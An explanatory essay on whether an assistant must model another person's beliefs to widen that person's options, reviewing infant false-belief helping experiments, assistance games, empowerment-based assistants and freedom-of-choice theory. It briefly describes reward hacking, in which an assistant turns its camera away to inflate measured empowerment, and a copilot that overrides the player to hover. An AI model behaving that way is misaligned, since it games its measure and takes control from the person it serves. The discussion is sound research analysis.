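# What an assistant must understand about another mind to widen that person's options

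## What do empowerment and theory of mind mean?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. Both ideas bear on how an assistant, usually an AI system, can help a person. It can estimate what she wants and pursue that, or it can increase her options, meaning the outcomes she could bring about by her own actions. Increasing her options seems to require much less of the assistant, since it never has to guess her goal. It is less clear whether the assistant can do this without knowing anything about her mind. An experiment with very small children is a good place to start, because the right help in it depends on what somebody else knows.

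### The helping experiment

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) gave children the chance to help an adult who could not open a box. There were two boxes, and each could be locked with a wooden pin. While the adult was out of the room, an experimenter taught the child how the pins worked. The adult came back with a stuffed caterpillar, showed it off for a minute and a half, and put it in one of the boxes. In one version, he then left to fetch his keys, and the experimenter secretly moved the toy to the other box and locked both. In the other version, he stayed and watched the move. In both versions, he then tugged twice at the lid of the box where he had first put the toy, failed to open it, and sat back looking puzzled. The researchers recorded which box the child opened or touched first.

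The adult does the same thing at the end of both versions, but he needs different help in each. If he didn't see the toy being moved, he has a false belief (a belief that does not match the world). He thinks the toy is in the box he is pulling at, and he presumably wants it, so the child should go to the other box. If he did see the toy being moved, he must want the empty box open for some reason other than getting the toy, so the child should unlock that box.

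Most eighteen-month-olds acted in line with this reasoning. When the adult had missed the move, 18 of 25 went to the box with the toy, compared with 4 of 25 when he had watched it. Two-and-a-half-year-olds showed the same pattern. Sixteen-month-olds leaned the same way, but they split almost evenly between the boxes when the adult had watched. Some infants also tried to tell the adult where the toy was, mainly by pointing. Ten did so when he had missed the move, and four when he had watched it.

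It is less obvious what the children understood. A child might believe that the adult thinks the toy is still in the first box, or she might register only that he does not know where it is and conclude that he would like to find it. Buttelmann and colleagues reject the second, simpler explanation. They argue that a child who thought the adult had no belief about the toy would have no reason to fetch it and would help him with the box in front of him, as most of the 18-month-olds did when he knew where the toy was. That argument seems too quick, because an adult who has lost track of his toy and is pulling at a box might well be searching for it, and a child can see this without working out where he thinks it is.

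Other laboratories have replicated part of the result. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, ran only the version in which the adult misses the move. Their infants chose the box with the toy more often than chance, but without the other version, we can't tell whether they would have acted differently for an adult who knew about the move. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, ran both versions, with advice from Buttelmann on the procedure. The table gives the number of children in each study who went first to the box with the toy.

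| Study | Age of children | Adult watched the move | Adult missed the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttelmann and colleagues | 2.5 years | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Buttelmann and colleagues | 18 months | 4 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Buttelmann and colleagues | 16 months | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Powell and colleagues | 17–20 months | not run | 59 of 94 |
| Priewasser and colleagues | 20–32 months | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

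The 13 in the last row includes two children who first opened the empty box, gleefully showed the adult that it was empty, and then fetched the toy. The original counting rule excludes them, which leaves 11, and the difference between the two versions could then be due to chance.

Some replications have failed outright. In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues, a group that includes several of the replicators, describe a version in which infants sat at a table and did not have to walk to the boxes. In its two experiments, 37% and then 58% of infants chose correctly, neither figure above chance. They also note that the original study lost 54% of its infants before analysis, many because they would not help at all or helped only with a parent beside them.

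Priewasser and colleagues also questioned what the task measures, even when it works. The two versions differ in more than what the adult knows. When he doesn't see the toy being moved, he has been enjoying it until he leaves, and someone hides it from him as a trick, so a child would naturally expect him to come back for it. When he watches the move, he sits by while other people handle the toy, so it is less clear that he still cares about it, or even that it is his. A child could respond to these differences without thinking about beliefs. Priewasser and colleagues call such reasoning teleological, meaning that the child sees what would make the situation better and helps to bring it about. For example, if it starts to rain at a birthday party, a child can see that the cake needs shelter without attributing a belief to anyone.

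To distinguish between the two explanations, they added a third box, which never held the toy, and had the returning adult tug at it. On the belief account, children should help her with the third box, because she thinks her toy is somewhere else and so cannot be looking for it there. On the teleological account, children should take her to the toy, because she still wants it back. Of the 24 children who went either to the third box or to the toy, 18 went to the toy. The extra box made the results harder to interpret, because about half the children across all conditions approached whichever box stood in the middle. With those choices removed, the data still favoured the teleological account over chance by a factor of about nine.

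So the experiment is weak evidence that toddlers represent false beliefs. Powell and colleagues suggest that 18-month-olds may track who knows and who does not, without representing what a mistaken person believes. Even this simpler ability is uncertain. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a preprint from a collaboration of many laboratories, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report that the anticipatory glances of 703 adults differed depending on whether an agent was knowing or ignorant, while those of 521 toddlers did not. However, the study tested where children look, not how they help.

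For the study of assistance, the structure of the task matters more than the age at which children master it. What the adult's tug at the lid means depends on whether he knows where the toy is, no matter who is helping. The three-box test complicates this, because a helper can do the right thing without representing a belief at all if the surrounding events make the goal clear enough.

### Beliefs, preferences and world-view

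Psychologists usually test theory of mind with a story. A character puts an object in one place, somebody moves it while she is away, and the child has to predict where she will look for it. Children pass from about age four, and Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, describe this result as highly robust, unlike the findings with infants. In their account, the story tests whether a child can represent how somebody else represents the world, including when that person is wrong.

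An observer may need to attribute preferences as well as beliefs. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, give the example of someone who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again. An onlooker concludes that he is hungry and wants something to eat. That is a guess about a preference, or what he would rather have, such as cheese over ham. His beliefs are what he takes to be true. He may have believed there was cheese on the top shelf, which would be false if his daughter had finished it at lunch.

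His world-view, by contrast, is the set of concepts he uses to describe the situation. Suppose he keeps kosher. He sorts food into meat, dairy and foods that are neither, and he doesn't eat meat and dairy in the same meal. A helper that sorts food only by calories could know everything in the fridge and still suggest melting the cheese over the beef. It would lack a distinction he cares about, so it could not even state his preference correctly. A false belief is easier to deal with. If he thinks there is still cheese in the fridge, someone can simply tell him it is gone.

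### From minds to models

To build an assistant, researchers must express these ideas in a form a computer can use. Most borrow that form from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and reward. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the toy is, which lids are locked and where the adult is sitting. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as pulling out a pin. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action the agent will take in each state, or the probability of each action it might take. A *reward function* represents preferences by giving each state a number for how good it is.

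People do not always choose the best action, and a model that assumed they did would break down at their first mistake. The usual repair is to treat them as *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better actions more often than worse ones, with a parameter β that sets how reliably. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value to the person of taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting what follows from it, then the probability of choosing $a$ is

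$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Suppose a person chooses between two boxes, one worth one unit more than the other. At β = 0 she picks at random. At β = 1 she picks the better box 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

The formula doesn't specify whose beliefs about the world to use when computing $Q$. If an observer uses the toy's real location, the adult who tugs at the empty box seems either to be careless (a low β) or to want the empty box. The tug makes sense if the observer instead uses what the adult believes about the toy's location.

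This matters for the standard model of helping someone whose goal is unknown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is now usually called the *assistance game*. An assistant and a person act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant does well only if the person does well by her own standard, so it has a reason to learn that standard from what she does, typically by Bayesian inference (revising the probability of each possible goal as evidence comes in).

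In a version of this game with the two boxes, the assistant considers two possible rewards, one for getting the toy and one for getting the empty box open, and it sees the adult tug at the empty box. If it assumes that he knows where the toy is, the tug is evidence that he wants the box open, but if it assumes that he didn't see the toy being moved, the tug is evidence that he wants the toy. The assistant therefore cannot infer his goal from the action without assuming something about what he believes. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes two other ways goal inference can go wrong: people may not choose in the noisy but roughly rational way the model assumes, and the true goal may not be among those the assistant is considering.

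### Empowerment

Empowerment avoids the question of the goal. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, and they built it on an idea from the theory of communication. A channel, such as a telephone line, takes in a signal at one end and delivers another, perhaps garbled, at the far end. Its *channel capacity* is the largest amount of information that the input can carry about the output. For empowerment the environment plays the part of the telephone line. The agent's actions go in, and a future state comes out. In the notation of Du and colleagues, the empowerment of a state $s$ is

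$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} I(\vec{A}_T ; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(\vec{A}_T ; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}_T, s).$$

Here $\vec{A}_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state after the last one. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first $H$ is the uncertainty about the final state before the agent's actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference measures how much the agent's actions determine the final state. The maximum is the largest difference that any way of choosing actions can achieve.

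We can do a small count with the boxes if we assume that the adult has two moves, one for each lid, and that at each move he can either lift the lid or leave it. We also assume that the state records only which lids are open.

- With both boxes locked, everything he can do ends with two closed boxes. That is one outcome, and $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.
- With one box unlocked, he can end with it open or closed. Two outcomes give 1 bit.
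- With both unlocked, he can end with neither open, either one open, or both. Four outcomes give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

In the last case the formula agrees with the count. If he picks each of the four courses of action with probability ¼, the uncertainty about the result is 2 bits before his actions are known and zero afterward.

When each action always has the same effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Chance lowers it. If a switch should turn a lamp on or off but does the opposite one time in ten, the person using it has about 0.53 bits of empowerment over the lamp instead of 1. A passenger in a boat without oars or a rudder might drift to any of a hundred beaches, but she has no empowerment because nothing she does affects which one she reaches.

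Whoever applies the definition chooses the horizon $T$ and how to describe the state. The horizon matters because a person with little control over the next minute may have much more over the next hour. The description matters because outcomes it does not distinguish count as one. In the formula, the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and does not adjust to what happens along the way. The result measures what a person could do with her actions, regardless of what she will do, because the probabilities inside the maximum are used only for the calculation and do not predict her behaviour.

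The calculation needs only a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities that connect them. It has no term for what the person believes, what she wants or how she would describe her situation. That is much of its appeal, and Du and colleagues have trained assistants to raise a person's empowerment without estimating her goal. But in the count above, unlocking either box alone is worth 1 bit, whether or not the adult saw the toy move. Adding the toy's position to the state would make unlocking the toy's box worth more, since the adult could then also take the toy out, but the increase would be the same for an adult who wants the empty box.

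Unlocking both boxes solves the problem in theory, because the adult can then reach all four outcomes, including the one he wants. But if he didn't see the toy being moved, he may open the first box, find it empty and give up, even though the toy is a few steps away in a box he could open. His empowerment was 2 bits throughout. If empowerment makes no reference to mental states, why would an assistant that maximises it need a theory of mind?

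## Can an assistant widen someone's options without knowing their goal?

Someone who holds a door open for a stranger whose arms are full doesn't need to know where the stranger is going. Most of what the stranger might want to do next is easier with the door open, and she loses nothing if she wants to stay where she is.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, build a general argument on examples like this. They start from the *instrumental convergence* hypothesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and staying alive. Researchers usually treat this as a reason to worry about powerful AI systems, but Franzmeyer and colleagues use it to argue that help can be general. If being able to reach many future states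 is useful for almost any goal, an assistant can increase the number of states a person can reach without asking what their goal is. They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues in support. If one action opens up a copy of everything that a second action does, plus some further states, then for most ways of drawing a reward function at random, the first action is more likely than the second to be best. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the first action is better for any particular person, who may want something that only the second leads to.

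Leaving the goal out also avoids the harm of a wrong guess, which would lead the assistant to work towards the wrong thing and maybe get in the person's way. Even if the assistant guesses correctly, it still has to decide who should do the work. Du and colleagues describe a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot that knew her destination could pick her up and carry her there, while a robot designed to increase her control would move the objects and let her walk.

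Even an assistant that doesn't know her goal must know something else about her. In another of Du and colleagues' illustrations, a robot controls several doors, and the person is too big to fit through one of them. A robot that didn't know her size would count that door as an option. Researchers have built several assistants that never estimate a goal, and each relies on some knowledge of this kind.

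### Help in a gridworld and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues train their assistant by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of her goal, such as avoiding collisions. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the assistant's estimate of her empowerment, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight given to that estimate.

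The researchers first tested this on a grid, where a simulated person heads for a goal square but cannot move the blocks in her way. The assistant can move the blocks, and it sees them and the person but not the goal. To estimate her empowerment, it samples 1,000 possible sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements they end in. They compared this assistant with others that infer the goal by updating the probability of each candidate square as she moves. In the harder layout, she starts in the centre with a block on each side.

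| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

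Empowerment never failed, but from the centre it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list. The step counts exclude failed trials, so the 2.27 for the longest list covers only the half of trials in which she arrived.

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person stopped next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no more movements to learn from, and they stayed like that until time ran out. An empowerment-maximising assistant would move the block because it takes up a square she could otherwise reach. But a human onlooker would probably have guessed what she was waiting for, so the comparison favours empowerment partly because the goal-inferring assistant had a poor model of her behaviour.

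To test their method with real people, the researchers used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they used a proxy. From each state, the program simulates ten random sequences of actions and measures the variance of the lander's final positions. A wider spread is supposed to mean that the player has more control. But chance also increases the spread, so by this measure the passenger in the drifting boat would have plenty of control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is reliable only if noise is low and about the same everywhere.

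Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, which received the players' key presses and could override them. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the copilot whose reward included the empowerment bonus, and in 17% with the other. They also rated their control of the lander higher with the first copilot, at 4.7 out of seven against 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The only significant difference in the ratings was that players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus had made parts of the task easier.

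Neither copilot in the study could see the flags, but both had trained on a reward for landing between them, so they had learned what kind of goal a player has. The result is therefore evidence that empowerment helps an assistant that already knows roughly what the person wants. When empowerment was given too much weight, the copilot took over from the player and hovered, because hovering preserves options that landing would end. People often have to give up options to achieve a goal, and an assistant that only keeps options open has no reason to let them.

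### Effective empowerment

The definition of empowerment takes a maximum over everything the person could do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues drop the maximum in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) and look at what she actually does. They define *effective empowerment* as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(a^H_t ; s^+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

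where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, $a^H_t$ is her action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead $s^+$ tends to lie and how much later moments count. The term $I$ is mutual information, as in the original definition.

A person can have empowerment but no effective empowerment. With both boxes unlocked, the adult who missed the move has 2 bits of empowerment. If he is certain to try the first box and then give up, his effective empowerment is zero, because his actions never vary and so carry no information. This zero reflects his mistake, even though the measure makes no reference to beliefs. But effective empowerment is also zero for a man who knows where the toy is and always goes straight to it. It is high only when behaviour varies, so a low value may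 mean that a person is stuck or that she knows what she wants.

To calculate the formula directly, an assistant would need the person's policy. Myers and colleagues instead estimate the formula's value from records of what the person did and what happened later, using three neural networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers. One network, $\phi$, takes the current state and both agents' actions. Another, $\phi'$, takes the state and the assistant's action but not the person's. The third, $\psi$, takes a later state. Contrastive learning trains the networks on a batch of moments and a batch of later states. It adjusts them so that multiplying a moment's list by a later state's list gives a high score when the state followed from that moment, and a low score when it came from somewhere else in the records.

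With enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is after that moment than it is in general. The difference between the two scores isolates the effect of her action:

$$\big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^{\top} \psi(s^+) \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}.$$

If turning left raises the chance that she is later at the stove from 20% to 80%, the logarithm for that outcome is 2 bits, and it is zero if she would have ended up there anyway. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, so it learns to bring about situations in which her choices affect the outcome.

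On the grid with two blocks, this method eventually did as well as Du and colleagues' assistant, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks it did better, and Du and colleagues' assistant did worse than one that moved at random. The researchers then tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, using a program trained to imitate human players in place of the person. The table gives the average reward in each of three kitchens.

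| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The random column is the most informative. Effective empowerment beat random by 21% to 40%, a real but moderate gain. Neither of the other methods clearly beat random, and both did far worse in the Cramped Room, so outperforming them is less impressive than it looks. These results suggest that the simulated cook could do much of the work alone as long as nobody stood in the way.

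The formal model has a single state that both agents observe in full, and the assistant must also be able to see the person's actions. Myers and colleagues warn that if the assistant can restrict what it observes, the assumption of a shared state could lead to *reward hacking*, in which an assistant scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, suppose a woman takes her umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home otherwise. An assistant that can see the rain can predict what she will do, so it learns nothing new from her action. If it turns its camera away from the window, it can no longer predict her action, so it learns a good deal from that action about where the umbrella will be. Her measured empowerment goes up even though she has gained nothing.

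The assumption also matters for the person being helped. In the box experiment, the state would include the toy's location, and the model would treat the adult as if he could see where the toy was.

Myers and colleagues list other limits. They did not test the method with real people. It can also work against a goal that narrows someone's options. For example, a couple who have a child give up many possible holidays, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. The experiments have only one person to help, whereas *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers bystanders who lose control as the person being helped gains it.

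### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

An assistant that increases someone's influence is only useful if the influence gets her what she wants. Myers and colleagues offer a theorem to connect the two. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, which means a long enough horizon, it states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}^\gamma_{\pi_R}(\pi_H).$$

$\mathcal{J}$ is her average reward across all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β is her reliability as a Boltzmann-rational chooser, and $e$ is about 2.718. The inequality sets a floor under her average reward. With β = 5 and an effective empowerment of 0.5, for example, the floor is 0.38. An assistant that raises her effective empowerment raises the floor, but her actual average reward may be well above it and could fall while the floor rises.

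The theorem needs three assumptions, and none of them is innocent.

- **Her possible goals are spread evenly over states.** She is as likely to want burnt soup as good soup. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can be adapted to other distributions by adding a term that favours the states people are likelier to want. But an assistant would need to know something about her goals to calculate it.
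- **Every state is reachable, given enough time.** This rules out permanent mistakes, such as smashing a vase or deleting the only copy of a file. These are cases where people particularly want an assistant to protect their options.
- **She chooses by the true consequences of her actions.** Her values $Q(s,a)$ come from the world as it is and from what the assistant will really do, so the theorem doesn't cover someone with a false belief, such as the adult who missed the move.

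The proof uses the second assumption to bound her effective empowerment by the information that her actions carry about her reward function. Over a very long horizon, the direct effect of any one action fades, and an early action remains connected to a distant state only through her goal, which shapes both. In the limit where the theorem applies, she can therefore have high effective empowerment only if an observer could learn a lot about her goal by watching her. The assistant never has to infer her goal, but the guarantee depends on her behaving in a way that would make that inference possible.

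One step in the proof also looks doubtful. An early lemma implies that if her options are worth between 0 and 1 to her, a single choice carries at most $(\beta/e)^2$ units of information about her goal. The next lemma multiplies this limit by the square of her expected reward, without justification. The resulting stricter limit fails when she chooses once between two boxes, is equally likely to want either, and values the one she wants at 1 and the other at 0. At β = 1 she picks the right box 73% of the time, so her choice carries 0.11 units of information (in natural logarithms) about which box she wants, but the stricter limit is 0.07. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about long horizons, but it leaves a gap in the proof.

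### Counting another agent's choices

An assistant can often see where someone goes without seeing what she did to get there. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore tried to measure options from states alone. Their *discrete choice* is the number of states the other agent can reach in $n$ steps. Their *entropic choice* is the entropy of the agent's state $n$ steps ahead, $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$, which also reflects how likely each state is. They also use *immediate choice*, the entropy of the agent's next action, because it is faster to compute.

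Entropic choice is the first term of the empowerment formula, without the subtraction for chance. If nothing in the environment is random, it equals the information that the agent's actions carry under its own policy. In a random environment, it can count chance as control, much like the variance proxy in *Lunar Lander*.

In one test, an agent could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the apple lay in a dead end, and the assistant only had to keep out of the way. The assistant succeeded in both tests when it had a long horizon and put enough weight on the future. With a short horizon and the same weight, it blocked the entrance to the dead end, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. The researchers also tested Du and colleagues' method with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 and kept clear of the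 dead end only at 1, so none of the three worked for both tests.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice for two harder games. In the first, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. An assistant trained to increase its partner's immediate choice did about as well as one trained to collect apples. In the second, a game of tag, three assistants trained to increase a runner's immediate choice protected it from pursuers better than assistants that shared the runner's reward. They suggest this is because immediate choice gives feedback at every moment, while the runner's reward mostly changes when a pursuer catches it.

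In both games, however, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the other agent's policy, to avoid errors in estimating it. The assistant's training signal therefore depended on exact knowledge of how its partner would act in every situation, which is much more than it could learn by watching. Immediate choice is also a strange measure to maximise. The researchers assume that the other agent is Boltzmann-rational, and such an agent is least predictable when its options are equally valuable, whether they are all good or all bad.

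### A coding assistant that stops early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the coding assistants that programmers already use. These assistants suggest the next piece of a program, and the programmer accepts it or types something else. Long suggestions often start well and then go wrong where the programmer had a decision to make. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and then stops.

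The *Empower* method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. It then takes the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold of $2^{-\eta}$ and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation. This threshold is about 80% when η = 0.32 and about 6% when η = 4.

Predictability bears on effective empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy. If the next piece of text is easy to predict, the programmer would have little influence by typing it, and the assistant may as well type it for her. But a variable's name can be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, so an assistant that stops at every unpredictable point will sometimes leave her a decision that doesn't matter.

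Eighteen people tried Empower on one of two programming problems and compared it with an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, which the paper reports as a "31% higher acceptance rate". They also deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. More of them found its suggestions relevant, but that difference could be due to chance.

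Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333, so at the reported acceptance rates people accepted roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long. Participants may have liked an assistant that interrupted them less. That would be a point in Empower's favour, but it wouldn't show that participants had more influence over the program. The reported measures do not include whether their programs worked.

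To test that, Ellis and colleagues replaced the programmer with a second language model and gave it 554 contest problems. In one pairing, this simulated programmer solved 28.2% of them with Empower, 17.0% with the same assistant untrained, and 9.7% with an assistant trained to suggest the next 20 tokens. The abstract's 192% gain seems to be over the 20-token assistant, while the gain over the untrained one is 66%. With another assistant model, it solved 21.8% with Empower and 19.8% with an untrained version limited to 10 tokens per suggestion, a difference small enough to be noise. The results also omit how many problems the simulated programmer solved alone, so it is hard to tell whether Empower helped or the other assistants lowered its score.

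It is also debatable whether this method ignores the programmer's goal. Empower has no variable for that goal, but its language model surely infers something about it, because to predict what she will type next, it has to use everything the text so far suggests about what she is trying to do.

### What the assistant still has to know

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explicitly brings goals back, without asking which one the person has, and uses an example to show why. A person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant lets her reach any of the goals. Another blocks all four and gives her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each move she can flip one switch or none, so there are $8^3 = 512$ ways things can go, or 9 bits. With the first assistant,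 she can reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or none, so there are 13 ways, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore give her the switches.

They count whole sequences of states here, while the original definition counts only the states she could end up in. The switches still score higher under the original definition, with 64 possible end states compared with five.

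Their alternative is *individual power*, a measure that Heitzig developed with Potham. It is calculated from a list of goals the person might have and how likely she would be to achieve each one if she tried. The switches give her no power in this sense. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also ties power to what people could achieve, and criticizes the information-theoretic measure for ignoring the limits of human rationality. To account for those limits, an assistant needs a model of how a person behaves when she has a given goal. Such a model is a good part of a theory of mind, even if the assistant never decides which goal she has.

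The older methods need less information, but they all need some. Each also uses a single set of world states for both the assistant and the person, and none represents which state the person believes the world is in.

| Method | Her actions | Her abilities | Her policy | State space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Must know which actions she has | Needs a simulator of what those actions do | Not needed; uses random actions | Shared |
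| Myers and colleagues | Must observe each one | Learns them from her behaviour | Learns from samples of it; the theorem assumes Boltzmann rationality | Shared, and both see all of it |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Not needed in principle | Infers them from the states she reaches | Assumes Boltzmann rationality; uses the policy itself in the harder games | Shared |
| Ellis and colleagues | Must see what she types | Assumes she writes like the training programs | Uses a language model in its place | The program text, which both can read |
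| Individual power | Must know which actions she has | Calculates her chance of achieving each possible goal | Needs a model of how she would pursue each goal | Shared, and both see all of it |

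## Which options count, and in whose terms?

To widen someone's options, an assistant must be able to tell when one set of options is wider than another. Economists and philosophers worked on this comparison long before anyone tried to build it into a machine, because they wanted to measure how free people are as well as how well off they are. They call the options available to a person an *opportunity set*, or menu. Their main disagreement is about whether anyone can compare two menus without knowing something about the person who will choose from them, and this question also applies to empowerment.

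### Freedom as a number

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer.

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- If someone adds the same new option to two menus, or removes a shared option from both, the ranking of the two menus stays the same.

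They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is by number of options, so a menu with more options offers more freedom and menus of equal size offer the same amount. In their own summary, they call this a "naive principle".

A small case shows how the proof works. One traveller can take the train or the bus, and another can drive or fly. By the first axiom, a traveller with only the train is as free as one with only the car. Adding the bus to both makes train-or-bus as free as car-or-bus. Likewise, a traveller with only the bus is as free as one with only the plane, and adding the car to both makes car-or-bus as free as car-or-plane. So the two travellers are equally free. If the first can also walk, she is freer than the second, because walk-or-train offers more freedom than the train alone, and adding the bus to both keeps that ranking.

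When chance plays no part, empowerment ranks menus in the same way. Anyone who builds an assistant to maximise empowerment has therefore accepted the three axioms, knowingly or not.

To find out which axiom matters most, Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens them one at a time. If the second axiom requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom, the one new ranking allowed treats all menus as equally free. If the third axiom also applies only to adding options, a ranking can count options up to some limit, such as five, and ignore the rest. Neither change allows the quality of the options to affect the ranking. The first axiom prevents that, because it treats a graduate whose only possible job is the one she loves as exactly as free as a graduate whose only possible job is the one she hates. Foster thinks this makes sense if we have no information that distinguishes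 one option from another, but usually we do.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. In an example that Foster adapts from him, one menu has a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another has a bad, an awful and a dismal one. By the counting rule, the two menus offer equal freedom. If the wonderful option is removed, the menu of bad options offers more freedom by the same rule.

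A defender of counting can reply that freedom and welfare are different. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes someone who prefers one option to another but ranks the two one-option menus equally, because she is judging only the freedom of choice they offer. That is a coherent position about the extent of freedom, but it doesn't help an assistant much, because the reason for widening a person's options was that she would be better off with them.

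Counting also goes wrong when options are nearly identical. A commuter who can take a red bus hardly becomes freer when the company adds a blue one on the same route. Ryan's *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012) summarises a later paper, from 2000, in which Pattanaik and Xu address this problem. They take as given which options are similar, sort the options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and count the fewest groups needed to include every option. The two buses and a train then count as two options. Ryan also describes Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert's proposal to treat options as points in a space and consider the range they cover, so that a new point between existing ones need not add any freedom.

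Unlike the original axioms, both repairs require somebody to specify which options are similar or which dimensions the space has. Most commuters don't care about the colour of a bus, but it might be the only thing a three-year-old cares about.

### Options for tastes that may change

The other extreme is an assistant that knows exactly what someone wants. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite job is civil engineering. On the standard economic view, a set of options is worth as much as its best option, so an assistant that knew Jill's preference could close off every other career without making her worse off.

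Most people would object to this, and one good reason is that Jill may change her mind. The economist David Kreps (1979) analysed the value of flexibility for someone who doesn't yet know what she will want when she chooses. Barberà and colleagues explain that she may sensibly prefer two options to her current favourite alone, because her preferences could reverse or the favourite could become unavailable.

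Kenneth Arrow turned the idea into a number in 1995. List the tastes a person might turn out to have, and let $p_j$ be the probability of taste $j$ and $u_j(a)$ the value of option $a$ to someone with that taste. The value of a menu $A$ is then

$$U(A) = \sum_j p_j \max_{a \in A} u_j(a).$$

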